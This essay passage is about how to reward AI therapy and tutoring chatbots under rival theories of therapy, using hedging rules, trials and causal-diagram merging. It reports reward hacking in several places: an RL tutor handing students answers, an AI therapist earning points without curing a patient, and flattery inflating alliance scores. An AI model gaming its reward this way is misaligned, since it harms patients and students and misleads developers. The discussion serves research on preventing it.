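The method assumes that early measures predict outcomes equally well in both sets of data. This assumption can fail when the patients differ. Onah and Gwar (2025), in *From Clinical Judgment to Machine Learning*, mention a model for predicting treatment outcomes in schizophrenia that did not generalise. The assumption can also fail when the treatment differs, since a good alliance with a chatbot may not predict the same outcomes as a good alliance with a human therapist.

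The key assumption is surrogacy. Among people with the same early measures and background, knowing who received the treatment must provide no further information about the long-term outcome. In practice, the early measures have to carry the whole effect:

chatbot → early measures → recovery a year later

The forecast will be wrong if the chatbot also affects recovery through something nobody measured, or if something unmeasured, such as a patient's sociability, influences both the early measures and recovery. Athey and colleagues show that their assumptions can't be tested with the two sets of data.

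Developers who use an early measure as a surrogate for later benefit are therefore making a claim about what causes that benefit. A developer who believes in common factors might measure alliance and hope at week four. If patients avoid relapse by facing feared situations, that index could score a chatbot that teaches exposure no higher than one that is merely friendly. A developer who counted only completed exposures could overlook the benefit of alliance and hope if those are what prevent relapse.

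Developers could measure both. Athey and colleagues recommend using several early measures, which is less demanding than choosing one theory because the true causal path only has to be among those measured. But the weights come from the older records. If sociable patients tend both to like their therapists and to recover, alliance will get a large weight even if it doesn't help anyone recover.

Technology companies have tested early measures more than anyone else, and their experience is fairly encouraging. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. Most thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the results at two weeks and at two months led to the same decision 95% of the time.

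The exceptions are closer to the problem with therapy. When Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and other low-quality content for some users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. The experts also warned about "metric gaming". Suppose that people who visit a site in the first week tend to be active two months later. A company that sends everyone a notification on day seven will get more early visits, but those visits will no longer predict later activity as they did before. Training a chatbot on an index of early measures games the metric systematically, since the algorithm searches for whatever raises those measures. Improving an early measure can even cause serious harm, as in the CAST trial, where drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats increased deaths.

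If developers reward early progress repeatedly, the AI could also earn more reward from a patient who never recovers than from one who does, as with weekly points for a good alliance. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder repeatedly gets a patient to pause handwashing briefly but never cures them. Developers could avoid this particular problem by giving a single reward based on the forecast at a fixed date, whether or not the patient was still using the chatbot.

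Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing substitutes for a well-run long experiment, even if a company can conduct only a few. A therapy company could train on the index and follow some of its patients for a year to check the index's forecasts.

### Tutors can test their students

Tutoring looks like an easier case, because a tutor can set a test as soon as the lesson ends. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained their tutor on simulated students, played by a small language model, with this reward:

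reward = share of the student's answers that are correct after the lesson − λ, if any AI judge rejects the teaching

The judges reject a lesson if the tutor gives away the answer or is otherwise unhelpful. A larger penalty λ makes teaching style matter more. These are some of the results:

| Penalty λ | Rise in students' success rate, in percentage points | Lessons in which the tutor gave away the solution |
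|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

When the researchers rewarded the tutor only for results, it mostly told students the answer. The test used the same problem as the lesson, and students could still read the conversation, so they could just copy the answer. The researchers had to add a rule about good teaching, which is a process reward.

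In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tried to fix the test instead. Their simulated student had to solve a new version of the problem with the tutor's words hidden, so that only what the student had written could help. This test no longer rewarded the tutor for handing over the solution, but it did not discourage it either. They therefore also penalised lessons where the tutor handed over the solution or made a factual error. When they removed those penalties, the tutor handed over the solution in 61% of lessons instead of 31%, but the students' measured gain hardly changed, falling from 0.25 to 0.23 on a scale where 1 is the maximum possible gain.

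Macina and colleagues object to telling students the answer, even if it works as well as teaching, because research on human learners suggests that people remember less of what they are told than of what they work out. Their simulated student can't show that difference, so they had to bring in the theory from outside the simulation.

The tutor did learn some good teaching practices. The share of its moves that asked students to justify their reasoning rose from 9.0% to 21.8%, although this was not part of the reward. But the share that asked students to work independently fell to zero, because the benefits of independent work appear over several problems and each lesson covered only one. A therapy chatbot rewarded at the end of each session could stop assigning homework for the same reason, including the practice journey for the woman who panics on trains.

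Trials with real students take longer but can provide better evidence. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* describes a five-month trial in high schools, in which students scored higher on an unaided final exam when a system adapted the order of practice problems to each student than when the order was fixed. Therapy has few comparable tests. A train journey without the chatbot would be a reasonable test of one woman's panic, but a patient with depression has no equivalent test to take at the end of a session.

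Developers could ask simulated patients to fill in the PHQ-9 instead. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared 17 language models playing patients with real people who had the same total scores on various questionnaires. The real people's answers varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the models' answers. Real people with PHQ-9 totals of 15 to 24 answered "not at all" to 10% to 15% of the questions, while the models did so for at most 4.5%. Models told that they were mildly depressed typically scored 12, above the mild range of 5 to 9. A chatbot trained to lower these scores would be learning to treat patients unlike most real ones.

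### Using outcomes as feedback

Human therapists have been getting outcome data for more than twenty years. In routine outcome monitoring, patients regularly fill in a short questionnaire and the therapist sees whether they are improving as expected. Therapists clearly need this feedback. *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice* cites figures from ordinary services in which 56% of patients showed no reliable change and 8% got worse. *Renewed Feedback-Informed Group Treatment for Patients with Anxiety and Depressive Disorders* reports that therapists are poor at noticing when patients deteriorate.

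Progress feedback has a small benefit. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* describes a meta-analysis of 58 studies in which feedback reduced symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations overall, and by 0.17 among patients who were not improving as expected. It also made patients less likely to drop out. Given the spread of scores in the community teams, 0.15 standard deviations would be about 1.3 points on the PHQ-9. *Efficacy of immediate patient feedback in emergency psychiatry* cites two earlier meta-analyses that disagreed, one that found an effect of 0.39 from three studies and another that found 0.10 from twelve, with no demonstrable effect at follow-up.

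Even 0.15 may be too high. *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders* points out that some trials judged success partly by the same measures they used for feedback. A therapist who sees a patient's answers every week may end up trying to improve those answers rather than the patient's condition.

The effect may be small partly because a therapist can learn from a bad score that something is wrong but not what to do about it. When researchers also gave therapists tools for deciding how to help patients who were off track, meta-analyses found effects of 0.35 to 0.49 for those patients. Some meta-analyses found effects that large without the tools, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But it fits the idea that outcome data are more useful to someone who has a theory about what to try next.

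A chatbot could use scores in the same way, as information about the patient it is treating. If the woman's panic attacks hadn't become less frequent after four weeks, it could ask her why, change its approach or refer her to a human therapist. Its training wouldn't have to reward lower scores, so it would be less likely to learn to manipulate them.

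## How can rival theories be combined in one reward?

Outcome data arrive slowly, so developers have to choose what to reward before they know which theory of therapy is right. They can hedge by choosing a reward that would work acceptably under several rival theories. Hedging rules differ in how much they favor the most likely theory over protection in case another one is right.

The ten-unit model is a simple test of each rule. If *a* is the effort spent on alliance and *t* the effort spent on technique, the benefit is √*a*, √*t* or the smaller of the two, depending on which theory is true.

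### Weighting each theory by its probability

A developer's credence in a theory is the probability they give it. Suppose a developer has a credence of 60% in the common-factors theory and 40% in the specific-factors theory. The standard rule in decision theory is to multiply the benefit under each theory by its credence and maximise the sum:

expected benefit = 0.6 × √*a* + 0.4 × √*t*

The best split is in proportion to the squares of the credences, 0.36 to 0.16, which gives alliance about 6.9 units and technique 3.1.

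| Units on alliance and technique | Benefit if the common-factors theory is true | Benefit if the specific-factors theory is true | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 3.16 | 0 | 1.90 |
| 6.9 and 3.1 | 2.63 | 1.75 | 2.28 |
| 5 and 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 |

Moving some of the 40% to the joint theory would not change the best split. Technique is the scarcer ingredient there, so the benefit under the joint theory is also √*t*.

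This rule doesn't depend on how many supporters of each theory the developer hired, as an average of raters' scores would. But someone has to choose the credences, and the research on therapy doesn't establish what they should be.

The result also depends on the square roots. If benefit were simply *a* or *t*, each unit on alliance would add 0.6 to the expected benefit and each unit on technique 0.4, so all ten would go to alliance. All ten would move to technique if the developer's credence in the common-factors theory fell from 51% to 49%. With square roots, the same fall would reduce alliance only from 5.2 units to 4.8.

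Backing one theory completely is the right choice if benefits are linear and the developer can't learn more before choosing. Even people who believe technique causes the benefit could agree to back whichever theory the evidence favours, if they had to decide before seeing the evidence. An even split would give patients a benefit of 5 under either theory. Backing the favoured theory would give them 10 if the evidence favoured the correct theory and 0 if it didn't, which averages more than 5 if the evidence is right more than half the time.

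The policy seems wrong for therapy mainly because benefits probably aren't linear. A patient whose therapist is already warm gains less from extra warmth than from a first useful exercise. If the square roots were correct, a developer who assumed linear benefits would get 1.90 instead of 2.28.

Developers can easily make that assumption without noticing. TherapyGym's reward adds up the scores for nine skills, so raising one skill from 5 to 6 earns as much as raising another from 1 to 2. If the developers took the square root of each score before adding, going from 1 to 2 would earn about twice as much as going from 5 to 6. That would push the chatbot towards a more even set of skills, though nobody has measured how sharply the real benefits diminish as a skill improves.

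### Easy points and missing theories

A reward that is easy to raise can crowd out the others. Suppose the reward model for alliance gives scores five times as large as the one for technique, perhaps because flattery raises them so easily. A developer with only 20% credence in the common-factors theory would then be maximising

0.2 × 5√*a* + 0.8 × √*t*

and alliance would get 6.1 of the ten units. The more theories a developer includes, the more likely it is that at least one of them comes with a reward that is easy to raise.

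The usual remedy is to rescale the rewards, for example by dividing each by the highest score the chatbot could reach on it. Alliance would then get only 0.6 units. But rescaling also removes real differences in benefit. If alliance could help patients five times as much as technique, it should get the 6.1 units even at a credence of 20%. Developers need to know whether a high score reflects a large benefit or just a scale with large numbers, which they can't determine from the scores alone.

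A worse problem arises if the true theory isn't on the list. Suppose many patients are depressed because they are lonely or in debt, and would benefit most from help finding company or sorting out their bills. Under both listed theories that help has no value, so the chatbot won't offer it, however carefully the developer sets the credences.

A developer may also list the true theory but give it too little credence. People tend to prefer simple theories, but the truth about therapy may be complicated, with different ingredients mattering for different patients at different stages. A developer who suspects this has a reason to spread effort across the theories more evenly than the credences suggest.

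### Preparing for the worst case

Some rules, such as maximin, don't use credences. Maximin chooses the split with the best worst-case result. For the common-factors and specific-factors theories, that means maximising the smaller of √*a* and √*t*, which gives five units to each and a benefit of 2.24 under either theory. The smaller of √*a* and √*t* is also the joint theory's formula, so a developer who can't choose between the two theories and uses maximin will train the same chatbot as one who is certain that the joint theory is true.

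Maximin gives an unlikely theory as much influence as a likely one. Suppose we add a theory under which alliance does nothing and technique does half as much as its defenders think, so that benefit = ½√*t*. Maximin now puts 2 units into alliance and 8 into technique, even if almost nobody believes the new theory. If we add a theory under which nothing helps, every split has the same worst case, so maximin can't be used to choose between them.

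Minimax regret avoids this problem by comparing each result with the best one possible under the same theory:

regret = best possible benefit if the theory is true − benefit obtained

The rule chooses the split whose largest regret is smallest. In the ten-unit model, it also recommends five units each, with a regret of 3.16 − 2.24, or about 0.93, under either single-factor theory. Adding the gloomy theory doesn't change this result, because no split would help patients much under that theory.

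The two rules can favor opposite allocations when the potential benefits differ in size. If alliance were three times as powerful, with a benefit of 3√*a*, minimax regret would assign it 7.1 units because neglecting it would forgo a large benefit. Maximin would assign it only 1 unit because even a little alliance would do a lot of good.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give another reason to consider regret. They trained simulated mice to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. A mouse trained for good average results could learn to run to the corner instead of the cheese, because mazes with the cheese elsewhere were rare. The remedy is to keep choosing mazes in which the mouse's regret is high. The researchers proved that ideal training of this kind prevents the mistake, and in their experiments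 the available methods made it less common.

A similar problem arises with therapy chatbots, since warmth and good technique may go together in most conversations and conflict in only a few. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the unusual mazes, whereas experts disagree about the right reward in the therapy conversations where warmth and technique conflict.

A developer can also set a minimum benefit under each theory and then maximise benefit under the most probable one. Suppose benefit under the specific-factors theory must be at least half its maximum, so √*t* must be at least 1.58. Technique then needs 2.5 units, and the other 7.5 can go to alliance. With credences of 60% and 40%, the expected benefit is 2.28, almost exactly the same as under the best split.

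Such floors are easy to explain to supporters of each theory, and they don't require precise credences. But their height is arbitrary, and high floors may be impossible to meet together. In the ten-unit model, no split gives both single-factor theories more than 71% of their maximum. With four theories that each required a different ingredient, the limit would be 50%.

### Optimising less

Developers who distrust every reward can also limit how hard the chatbot pursues it. One common method is to start from a policy they trust, such as the way experienced therapists respond, and charge the chatbot for moving away from it:

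score = reward − *β* × distance from the trusted policy

A larger *β* keeps the chatbot closer to the trusted therapists. Suppose the developer rewards alliance alone, the trusted therapists spend five units on each ingredient, and the score is √*a* − 0.05 × (*a* − 5)². The chatbot then spends 6.9 units on alliance, by coincidence the same split as before. If the trusted therapists spent only 2 units on alliance, the chatbot would spend 4.4. If they split their effort evenly but the penalty were ten times weaker, it would spend all 10.

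The quality of the trusted policy therefore matters a lot. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a strong penalty for departing from a poor policy limits how good the new one can become, while a weaker penalty lets the system exploit the reward again. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that the penalty limits how much a policy changes but not the direction of the change.

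Sometimes no strength of penalty works. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a search for a penalty under which a policy that pursued the true goal would score higher than both the cautious starting policy and one that exploited the reward. In two of the four simulated worlds, the search found no such penalty in any run. The good policy differed so much from the starting one that any penalty strong enough to stop the exploit also stopped the improvement.

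Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out how much improvement a developer can count on. They consider every possible true reward that has a correlation of *r* with the proxy under the trusted policy, and calculate the result under the worst of them. In simplified form, with everything in standard units:

guaranteed gain = *r* × (rise in the proxy) − √(1 − *r*²) × (change in behaviour that doesn't raise the proxy)

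As an illustration, suppose *r* is 0.28, about the correlation between alliance and outcome in human therapy, although that correlation is measured across patients and the formula needs one measured across a system's actions. If the proxy rises by 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.28 minus 0.96 times the rest of the change. The developer can be sure that patients benefit only if the rest of the change is smaller than 0.29. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the trusted therapists never do, so it wouldn't apply to a chatbot that messaged patients fifty times a day.

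A quantiliser limits optimisation by picking at random from the high-scoring options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced the idea in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. A chatbot using this method would pick from, say, the top 10% of replies that a trusted therapist might give. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful but fools the judge, as in the earlier example, harmful replies make up at most 1% of that group, so the chatbot sends one at most 1% of the time.

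*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where the trusted distribution comes from. If the trusted therapists in the ten-unit model spend between 3 and 7 units on alliance, with every amount equally common, a quantiliser that is rewarded for alliance and picks from the top 10% will spend between 6.6 and 7, which is a reasonable hedge. If the therapists' spending instead ranges evenly from 0 to 10, the quantiliser will spend at least 9. The method protects patients from replies that are rare among therapists but not from a mistaken theory that many therapists share.

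A developer can also train several reward models and be cautious when they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three popular ways of combining them are versions of one formula:

combined reward = −*β* × log(average of e^(−reward/*β*))

When *β* is very large, this is close to the ordinary average, and when *β* is very small, it is close to the lowest score. In between, if the scores follow a bell curve, it equals the average minus a multiple of their variance. In the ten-unit model, with credences of 60% and 40% and a penalty equal to the variance, this last version allocates 5.4 units to alliance and 4.6 to technique. This result falls between those of credence weighting and maximin.

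This caution works only if the reward models make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number of judges = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation between their errors)

Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no panel with that correlation, however large, is equivalent to more than two. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Ten reward models trained on CBT therapists' ratings might agree closely, but their agreement would not be evidence that CBT's theory is right. To detect a shared error, a developer would need to include models trained on other theories, or compare the scores with something outside the panel, such as patients' outcomes.

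### Merging the experts' diagrams

All these rules combine the benefits that rival theories predict. A developer could instead try to merge the experts' causal diagrams into one and base the reward on that.

*Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) explains that averaging experts' probabilities can create links that none of them believes in. Suppose two therapists agree that bonding with a chatbot is unrelated to doing therapy homework. One expects 80% of patients to bond and 80% to do the homework, so that 64% do both. The other expects 20% and 20%, so that 4% do both. Averaging their forecasts gives 50% for bonding, 50% for homework and 34% for both. But if bonding and homework were unrelated, only 25% would do both, so the averages imply a link that both therapists deny.

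Bradley and colleagues therefore suggest merging the arrows first and the probabilities afterwards. They prove, however, that with three or more variables no rule for merging arrows can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule accepts any set of diagrams without loops.
- The merged diagram never contains a loop.
- Whether the merged diagram includes an arrow depends only on which experts include that arrow, and the rule doesn't lean towards including or omitting it.
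- No single expert's diagram always wins.

A majority vote shows the difficulty. Imagine three experts with these views:

- Alliance → homework → recovery
- Homework → recovery → alliance
- Recovery → alliance → homework

The arrows from alliance to homework, from homework to recovery and from recovery to alliance each get two votes out of three. Together they form a loop, although no expert drew one.

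The experts can avoid loops by agreeing on the order of events. If the variables are alliance in week three, homework in week four and recovery in week eight, every arrow must point forwards in time. They could also require more than two-thirds of the votes for each arrow, though the diagram might then have few arrows. Or they could let one trusted expert draw the diagram, which is roughly what developers do when they adopt one school's rating scale.

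Another example from Bradley and colleagues fits the therapy dispute closely. Suppose every expert agrees that therapy causes recovery, but a third think it works through alliance, a third through changed thoughts and a third through hope. No arrow gets a majority, so the merged diagram is empty. It would suggest that therapy doesn't work, which every expert rejects. Bradley and colleagues describe the problem but don't offer a solution.

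Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, avoid the impossibility result by merging only compatible diagrams. For each shared variable, they check whether one expert's account of its causes includes everything in the other's. If so, they use the fuller account. For example, one expert might draw alliance → recovery and another alliance → homework → recovery. If they agree on how much recovery each level of alliance brings, the first expert has only left out a step, and the merged diagram is the second expert's.

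The merged diagram preserves every conclusion that the experts could draw from their own diagrams. Alrajeh and colleagues say their method breaks only one of the conditions, that a method should not favour including or omitting an arrow, and they consider that condition unreasonable. This is a little generous, because their method produces no merged diagram when the experts' views are incompatible.

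Simple diagrams for the two camps would look like this:

- **Common factors:** warmth → alliance → recovery
- **Specific factors:** exercises → less avoidance → recovery

If each camp has only left out the other's variables, a looser version of the method can merge their theories into one diagram, with arrows to recovery from both alliance and reduced avoidance. But the diagram doesn't show how the two causes combine. Benefit might be √*a* + √*t*, so that each helps on its own, or it might be the smaller of the two, as in the joint theory. Alrajeh and colleagues found the same gap when they merged two accounts of how prisoners become radicalised.

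If each camp has considered the other's arrow and rejected it, the diagrams are incompatible. The method can then split them into parts and merge the parts that agree. Both camps could accept that warmth improves alliance and that exercises reduce avoidance, and disagree only about the arrows into recovery. A developer would then know to investigate those arrows, but wouldn't know how to weight the reward.

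For conflicts that remain, Alrajeh and colleagues calculate a probability for each compatible group of experts. They treat the experts' chances of being right as independent, then rule out the impossible combinations. If one expert has a 60% chance of being right and a rival has 40%, the chance that only the first is right is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the chance that only the second is right is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Excluding the cases where both or neither are right leaves the first with 69% and the second with 31%. If the developer's original 60% and 40% already allowed for only one theory being true, this step would count that fact twice, and credence weighting would give alliance more than 8 units instead of 6.9.

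Some disagreements arise only because experts have studied different things. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2018) proposes using the account of the expert who considered more possible causes, provided it can explain what the other observed. Suppose one researcher finds that alliance predicts recovery, and another who also measured early improvement finds that early improvement accounts for the whole link. The second researcher's causal diagram can explain the first's result, so under this rule it should replace the first's diagram. The rule could settle some arguments about alliance, but not those between experts who have considered the same causes.

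### Reassuring a person with obsessive fears

Hedging is hardest when a response that is beneficial under one theory is harmful under another. For example, a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) fears that he hit a cyclist while driving home. He has driven back twice and found nothing. He asks a chatbot to confirm that he didn't hurt anyone, and an hour later he asks again.

A reward for comfort or mood favours telling him that everything is fine. On the cognitive-behavioural account, such reassurance makes the disorder worse. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* explains that reassurance lowers his anxiety for a while but stops him finding out that nothing terrible happens without it. Reassurance also passes some of the responsibility to whoever gives it. A chatbot may be especially risky because, as *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive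 and Related Disorders* notes, it is quick, patient and agreeable. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* describes one such patient, though a single case can't show how common the problem is.

Supporters of common factors need not favour endless reassurance, because the plan that Wampold's theory calls for might limit it. But a developer who turned his theory into a reward for feeling comforted would leave out the plan. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* adds that patients and their families often see reassurance as support, and that researchers haven't clearly defined the difference between the two.

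Suppose the chatbot has three possible policies, with these invented benefits:

| Policy | Benefit if comfort heals | Benefit if reassurance feeds the fear | Expected benefit with credences of 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure him every time | 6 | −6 | 1.2 |
| Refuse curtly and set an exposure exercise | −4 | 6 | 0 |
| Reassure him every second time | 1 | −3 | −0.6 |

The third policy, a compromise, is worse on average than following either theory consistently. If comfort heals, the policy's unpredictability damages his trust. If reassurance feeds the fear, he learns to keep asking until he gets it. The policy would not be the best of the three whatever credence we gave each theory. Splitting effort worked in the ten-unit model because the first few units of each ingredient did the most good. Here, half of each treatment does much less than half the good.

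The hedging rules handle this case badly:

| Rule | Choice among the three policies |
|---|---|
| Credence weighting | Reassure every time, with an expected benefit of 1.2 |
| Maximin | Reassure every second time, because −3 is the least bad worst case |
| Minimax regret | Reassure every second time, with a largest regret of 9, against 10 and 12 |
| Average minus variance | Reassure every second time, because the two theories disagree least about it |
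| A floor of zero under each theory | None of them |
| Staying near a trusted policy | Reassure if the trusted policy is an agreeable chatbot's, refuse if it is an OCD specialist's |
| Merging the diagrams | No choice, because the theories disagree about the effect of reassurance on later fear |

Maximin and minimax regret select the compromise because they guard against extremes. Credence weighting avoids the compromise but selects the policy that would do the most harm if the cognitive-behavioural account is right.

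A developer could do better by using different credences for different conditions. A 60% credence in the cognitive-behavioural account might be reasonable for therapy in general, but exposure and response prevention has good support for OCD. *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* lists it among the evidence-based treatments. Wampold disputes what that evidence proves. If the developer nevertheless raised the credence to 80% for OCD, the expected benefit would be 4 for refusing and −3.6 for reassuring.

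Looking for a better reply may help even more. The chatbot could tell the man that his fear sounds exhausting, explain why it won't answer the question again, and keep him company while the urge to check fades. Suppose this reply has a benefit of 3 if comfort heals and 5 if reassurance feeds the fear. Its expected benefit is then 3.8 with the original credences, its worst case is 3 and its largest regret is 3. It would be the best choice under credence weighting, maximin, minimax regret, the variance penalty and the floor of zero.

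That suggests that when someone with OCD keeps asking about the same obsessive fear, the reply should be warm but not repeat the reassurance. Other people, such as a patient who asks once whether a panic attack can kill her, could still get a direct answer. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* proposes related strategies for clinicians, including teaching patients how chatbots can reinforce the cycle and helping them tolerate distress, but nobody has tested whether these work.

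The chatbot also has to recognise who has OCD. Between 1% and 3% of people have it at some point in their lives. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users have it, and the chatbot identifies 18 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, or 49 people. Only 18 of the 67 people it flags would have OCD. Counting repeated questions about the same fear should make its flags more accurate, but some people who ask repeatedly have a real reason to worry. For example, a man who heard a thud and never went back to check should do so.

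## When is it better to test the theories than to average them?

Evidence can change a developer's credences, which the hedging rules treat as fixed. If a developer can still find out which theory is right, learning first will almost always be better than settling on the most likely reward or a weighted average of several.

### What a test is worth

The developer has 60% credence in the common-factors theory and 40% in the specific-factors theory. In the ten-unit model, the best hedge has an expected benefit of 2.28. If the developer knew which theory was true, they could put all ten units into the right ingredient, for a benefit of 3.16. Learning which theory is true is therefore worth up to 0.88 per patient.

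Suppose the developer gives 1,000 patients a chatbot devoted entirely to alliance and another 1,000 a chatbot devoted entirely to technique. Whichever theory is true, half of the patients get 3.16 units of benefit and half get none. The average is 1.58, which is 0.70 less than the hedge would give them, so the trial loses 1,400 units of benefit in total. If the trial clearly shows which theory is true, every later patient gains 0.88 over the hedge, and those gains make up for the loss after about 1,600 patients.

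Real trials can favour the wrong theory. If this one had an 80% chance of favouring the true theory, the developer should still hedge afterwards, with a credence of 86% in the common-factors theory after a result in its favour, or 73% in the specific-factors theory after the opposite result. The expected gain falls to 0.34 per patient, and the trial yields a net benefit after about 4,100 patients. A popular chatbot could reach that number in a day, but a single clinic might never treat that many, so it should probably hedge instead of running the trial.

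A trial is worth nothing if the developer would choose the same reward whatever the result.

### How uniform training hides a mistake

A developer who trains every copy of a chatbot on one theory also stops producing the evidence that could count against it. Estimating the effect of warmth requires comparing patients who got more of it with patients who got less. If training shrinks the spread in warmth to a tenth of what it was, an equally precise estimate takes 100 times as many patients, and if every patient gets the same amount of warmth, the effect can't be estimated.

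*Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* (Watkins and Newbold, 2020) finds this flaw in Jacobson's well-known trial of cognitive therapy. All three groups received behavioural activation, so the trial couldn't show what behavioural activation contributed.

Testing the chatbot with the rubric used to train it, as Huang and colleagues did with the CTRS, makes the problem harder to notice. If rival companies adopt the same rubric as a benchmark, even a comparison of their products will include little variation in the theories behind them.

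The economist Charles Manski describes a similar loss in public policy. In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, he argues that favoring the existing policy can prevent a society from learning the merits of new ones.

### Splitting the patients

The hedges in the ten-unit model divide each patient's treatment between two ingredients. Manski (2009) instead divides the patients between two treatments in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*. He imagines a disease that kills everyone it infects. One of two drugs cures it, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If doctors give each drug to half the population, exactly half will survive. If a second wave of infections comes later, doctors will know which drug to use.

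In that example, giving everyone the same drug would also reveal the answer, because untreated patients always die. But depression can lift or worsen without treatment, so developers need both groups at the same time.

Manski's rule for choosing the shares is minimax regret. Suppose an existing treatment has a known benefit *A*, and a new one has an unknown benefit somewhere between *L* and *U*. If the new treatment turns out better, the regret is at most (*U* − *A*) times the share of people who got the old one. If it turns out worse, the regret is at most (*A* − *L*) times the share who got the new one. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens when

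share given the new treatment = (*U* − *A*) ÷ (*U* − *L*)

Manski applies this to an invented school programme. Pupils on the ordinary curriculum complete 2.7 of the four grades of high school on average. Nothing is known about the new programme, so its average could be anything from 0 to 4, and its share is 1.3 ÷ 4, or 32.5%. Each year's results narrow the range, and the school district recalculates:

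| Years of results | Possible average under the new programme | Share of new pupils who get it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 32.5% |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 100% |

Unlike an ordinary trial, this adaptive version draws on everyone the policy is meant for instead of a small group of volunteers, and it tracks the outcome that matters as it unfolds. It also doesn't keep the old treatment by default until the new one passes a test of statistical significance. Each year's pupils get the split that minimises regret for them, so nobody has to accept a worse deal for the sake of later pupils.

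Whether to give every patient a mix of treatments or give different patients different treatments depends on how the ingredients combine. In the ten-unit model, giving every patient five units of each ingredient yields a benefit of 2.24 under either single-factor theory, while giving half the patients ten units of one and half ten units of the other yields an average of only 1.58. But for the man with obsessive fears about a cyclist, reassuring him every second time had a benefit of 1 if comfort heals and −3 if reassurance feeds the fear. Reassuring half of such patients every time and the other half never would average 1 under the first theory and 0 under the second, so it does at least as well under both and produces evidence about which is right. The warm reply without reassurance would still do better than either approach.

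### Switching components on and off

A factorial trial uses patients more efficiently by varying several components at once. With two components, there are four groups, which receive neither component, only the first, only the second, or both. To find the average effect of a component, researchers compare everyone who received it with everyone who did not, so each patient contributes to both estimates. Researchers can also detect an interaction, meaning that one component's effect depends on whether the other is present.

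Watkins and Newbold designed such a trial, IMPROVE-2, with seven components of online CBT. They calculated that it needed 736 participants, while seven separate trials would have needed 5,152. They used 32 of the 128 possible combinations of components, and every participant received at least one component. Leaving out combinations requires researchers to assume that interactions among three or more components are negligible.

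They also warn against confusing a component with a mechanism. Even if behavioural activation proves effective, it may work by changing how people think.

### Five skills on a smartphone

*Cognitive behavioral therapy skills via a smartphone app for subthreshold depression* (Furukawa, Tajika and colleagues, 2025) reports on RESiLIENT, the largest trial of this kind so far, which tested CBT skills in 3,936 adults in Japan with mild symptoms of depression. The app taught five skills: behavioural activation, restructuring thoughts, problem solving, asserting oneself, and sleeping better. Of the twelve groups of about 328 people, five learned one skill each, four learned behavioural activation plus one other skill, and three were controls. One control group waited for treatment, one read about exercise, diet and dental care, and one filled in the PHQ-9 every week and received encouraging emails.

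The groups formed four overlapping two-by-two trials. These are the average falls in PHQ-9 score over six weeks in the first of them:

| | Without restructuring thoughts | With restructuring thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| **Without behavioural activation** | 0.65 (waiting) | 2.48 |
| **With behavioural activation** | 2.86 | 2.82 |

On average, behavioural activation added about 1.3 points (0.38 standard deviations) and restructuring thoughts added about 0.9 (0.27). The other three skills had average effects of 0.24 to 0.27 standard deviations. But these averages can mislead. In the table, people who learned both behavioural activation and restructuring improved by 2.8 points, no more than people who learned behavioural activation alone. If the two skills had helped independently, people who learned both would have improved by about 4.7 points. All four two-by-two trials had the same pattern.

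Furukawa and colleagues attribute this to what all the skills groups shared. Everyone who learned a skill also got encouraging emails, a weekly questionnaire and a reason to expect improvement, and learning a second skill didn't add these again. In an analysis added later, they estimated the effects of the shared features and the skills separately. At week 6, the shared features lowered depression by 0.18 standard deviations and each skill lowered it by a further 0.16 to 0.28, while being on the waiting list raised it by 0.17. By week 26, the shared features no longer had a detectable effect, but each skill still lowered depression by 0.22 to 0.34. People who had learned two skills were now slightly better off (by 0.08) than people who had learned one.

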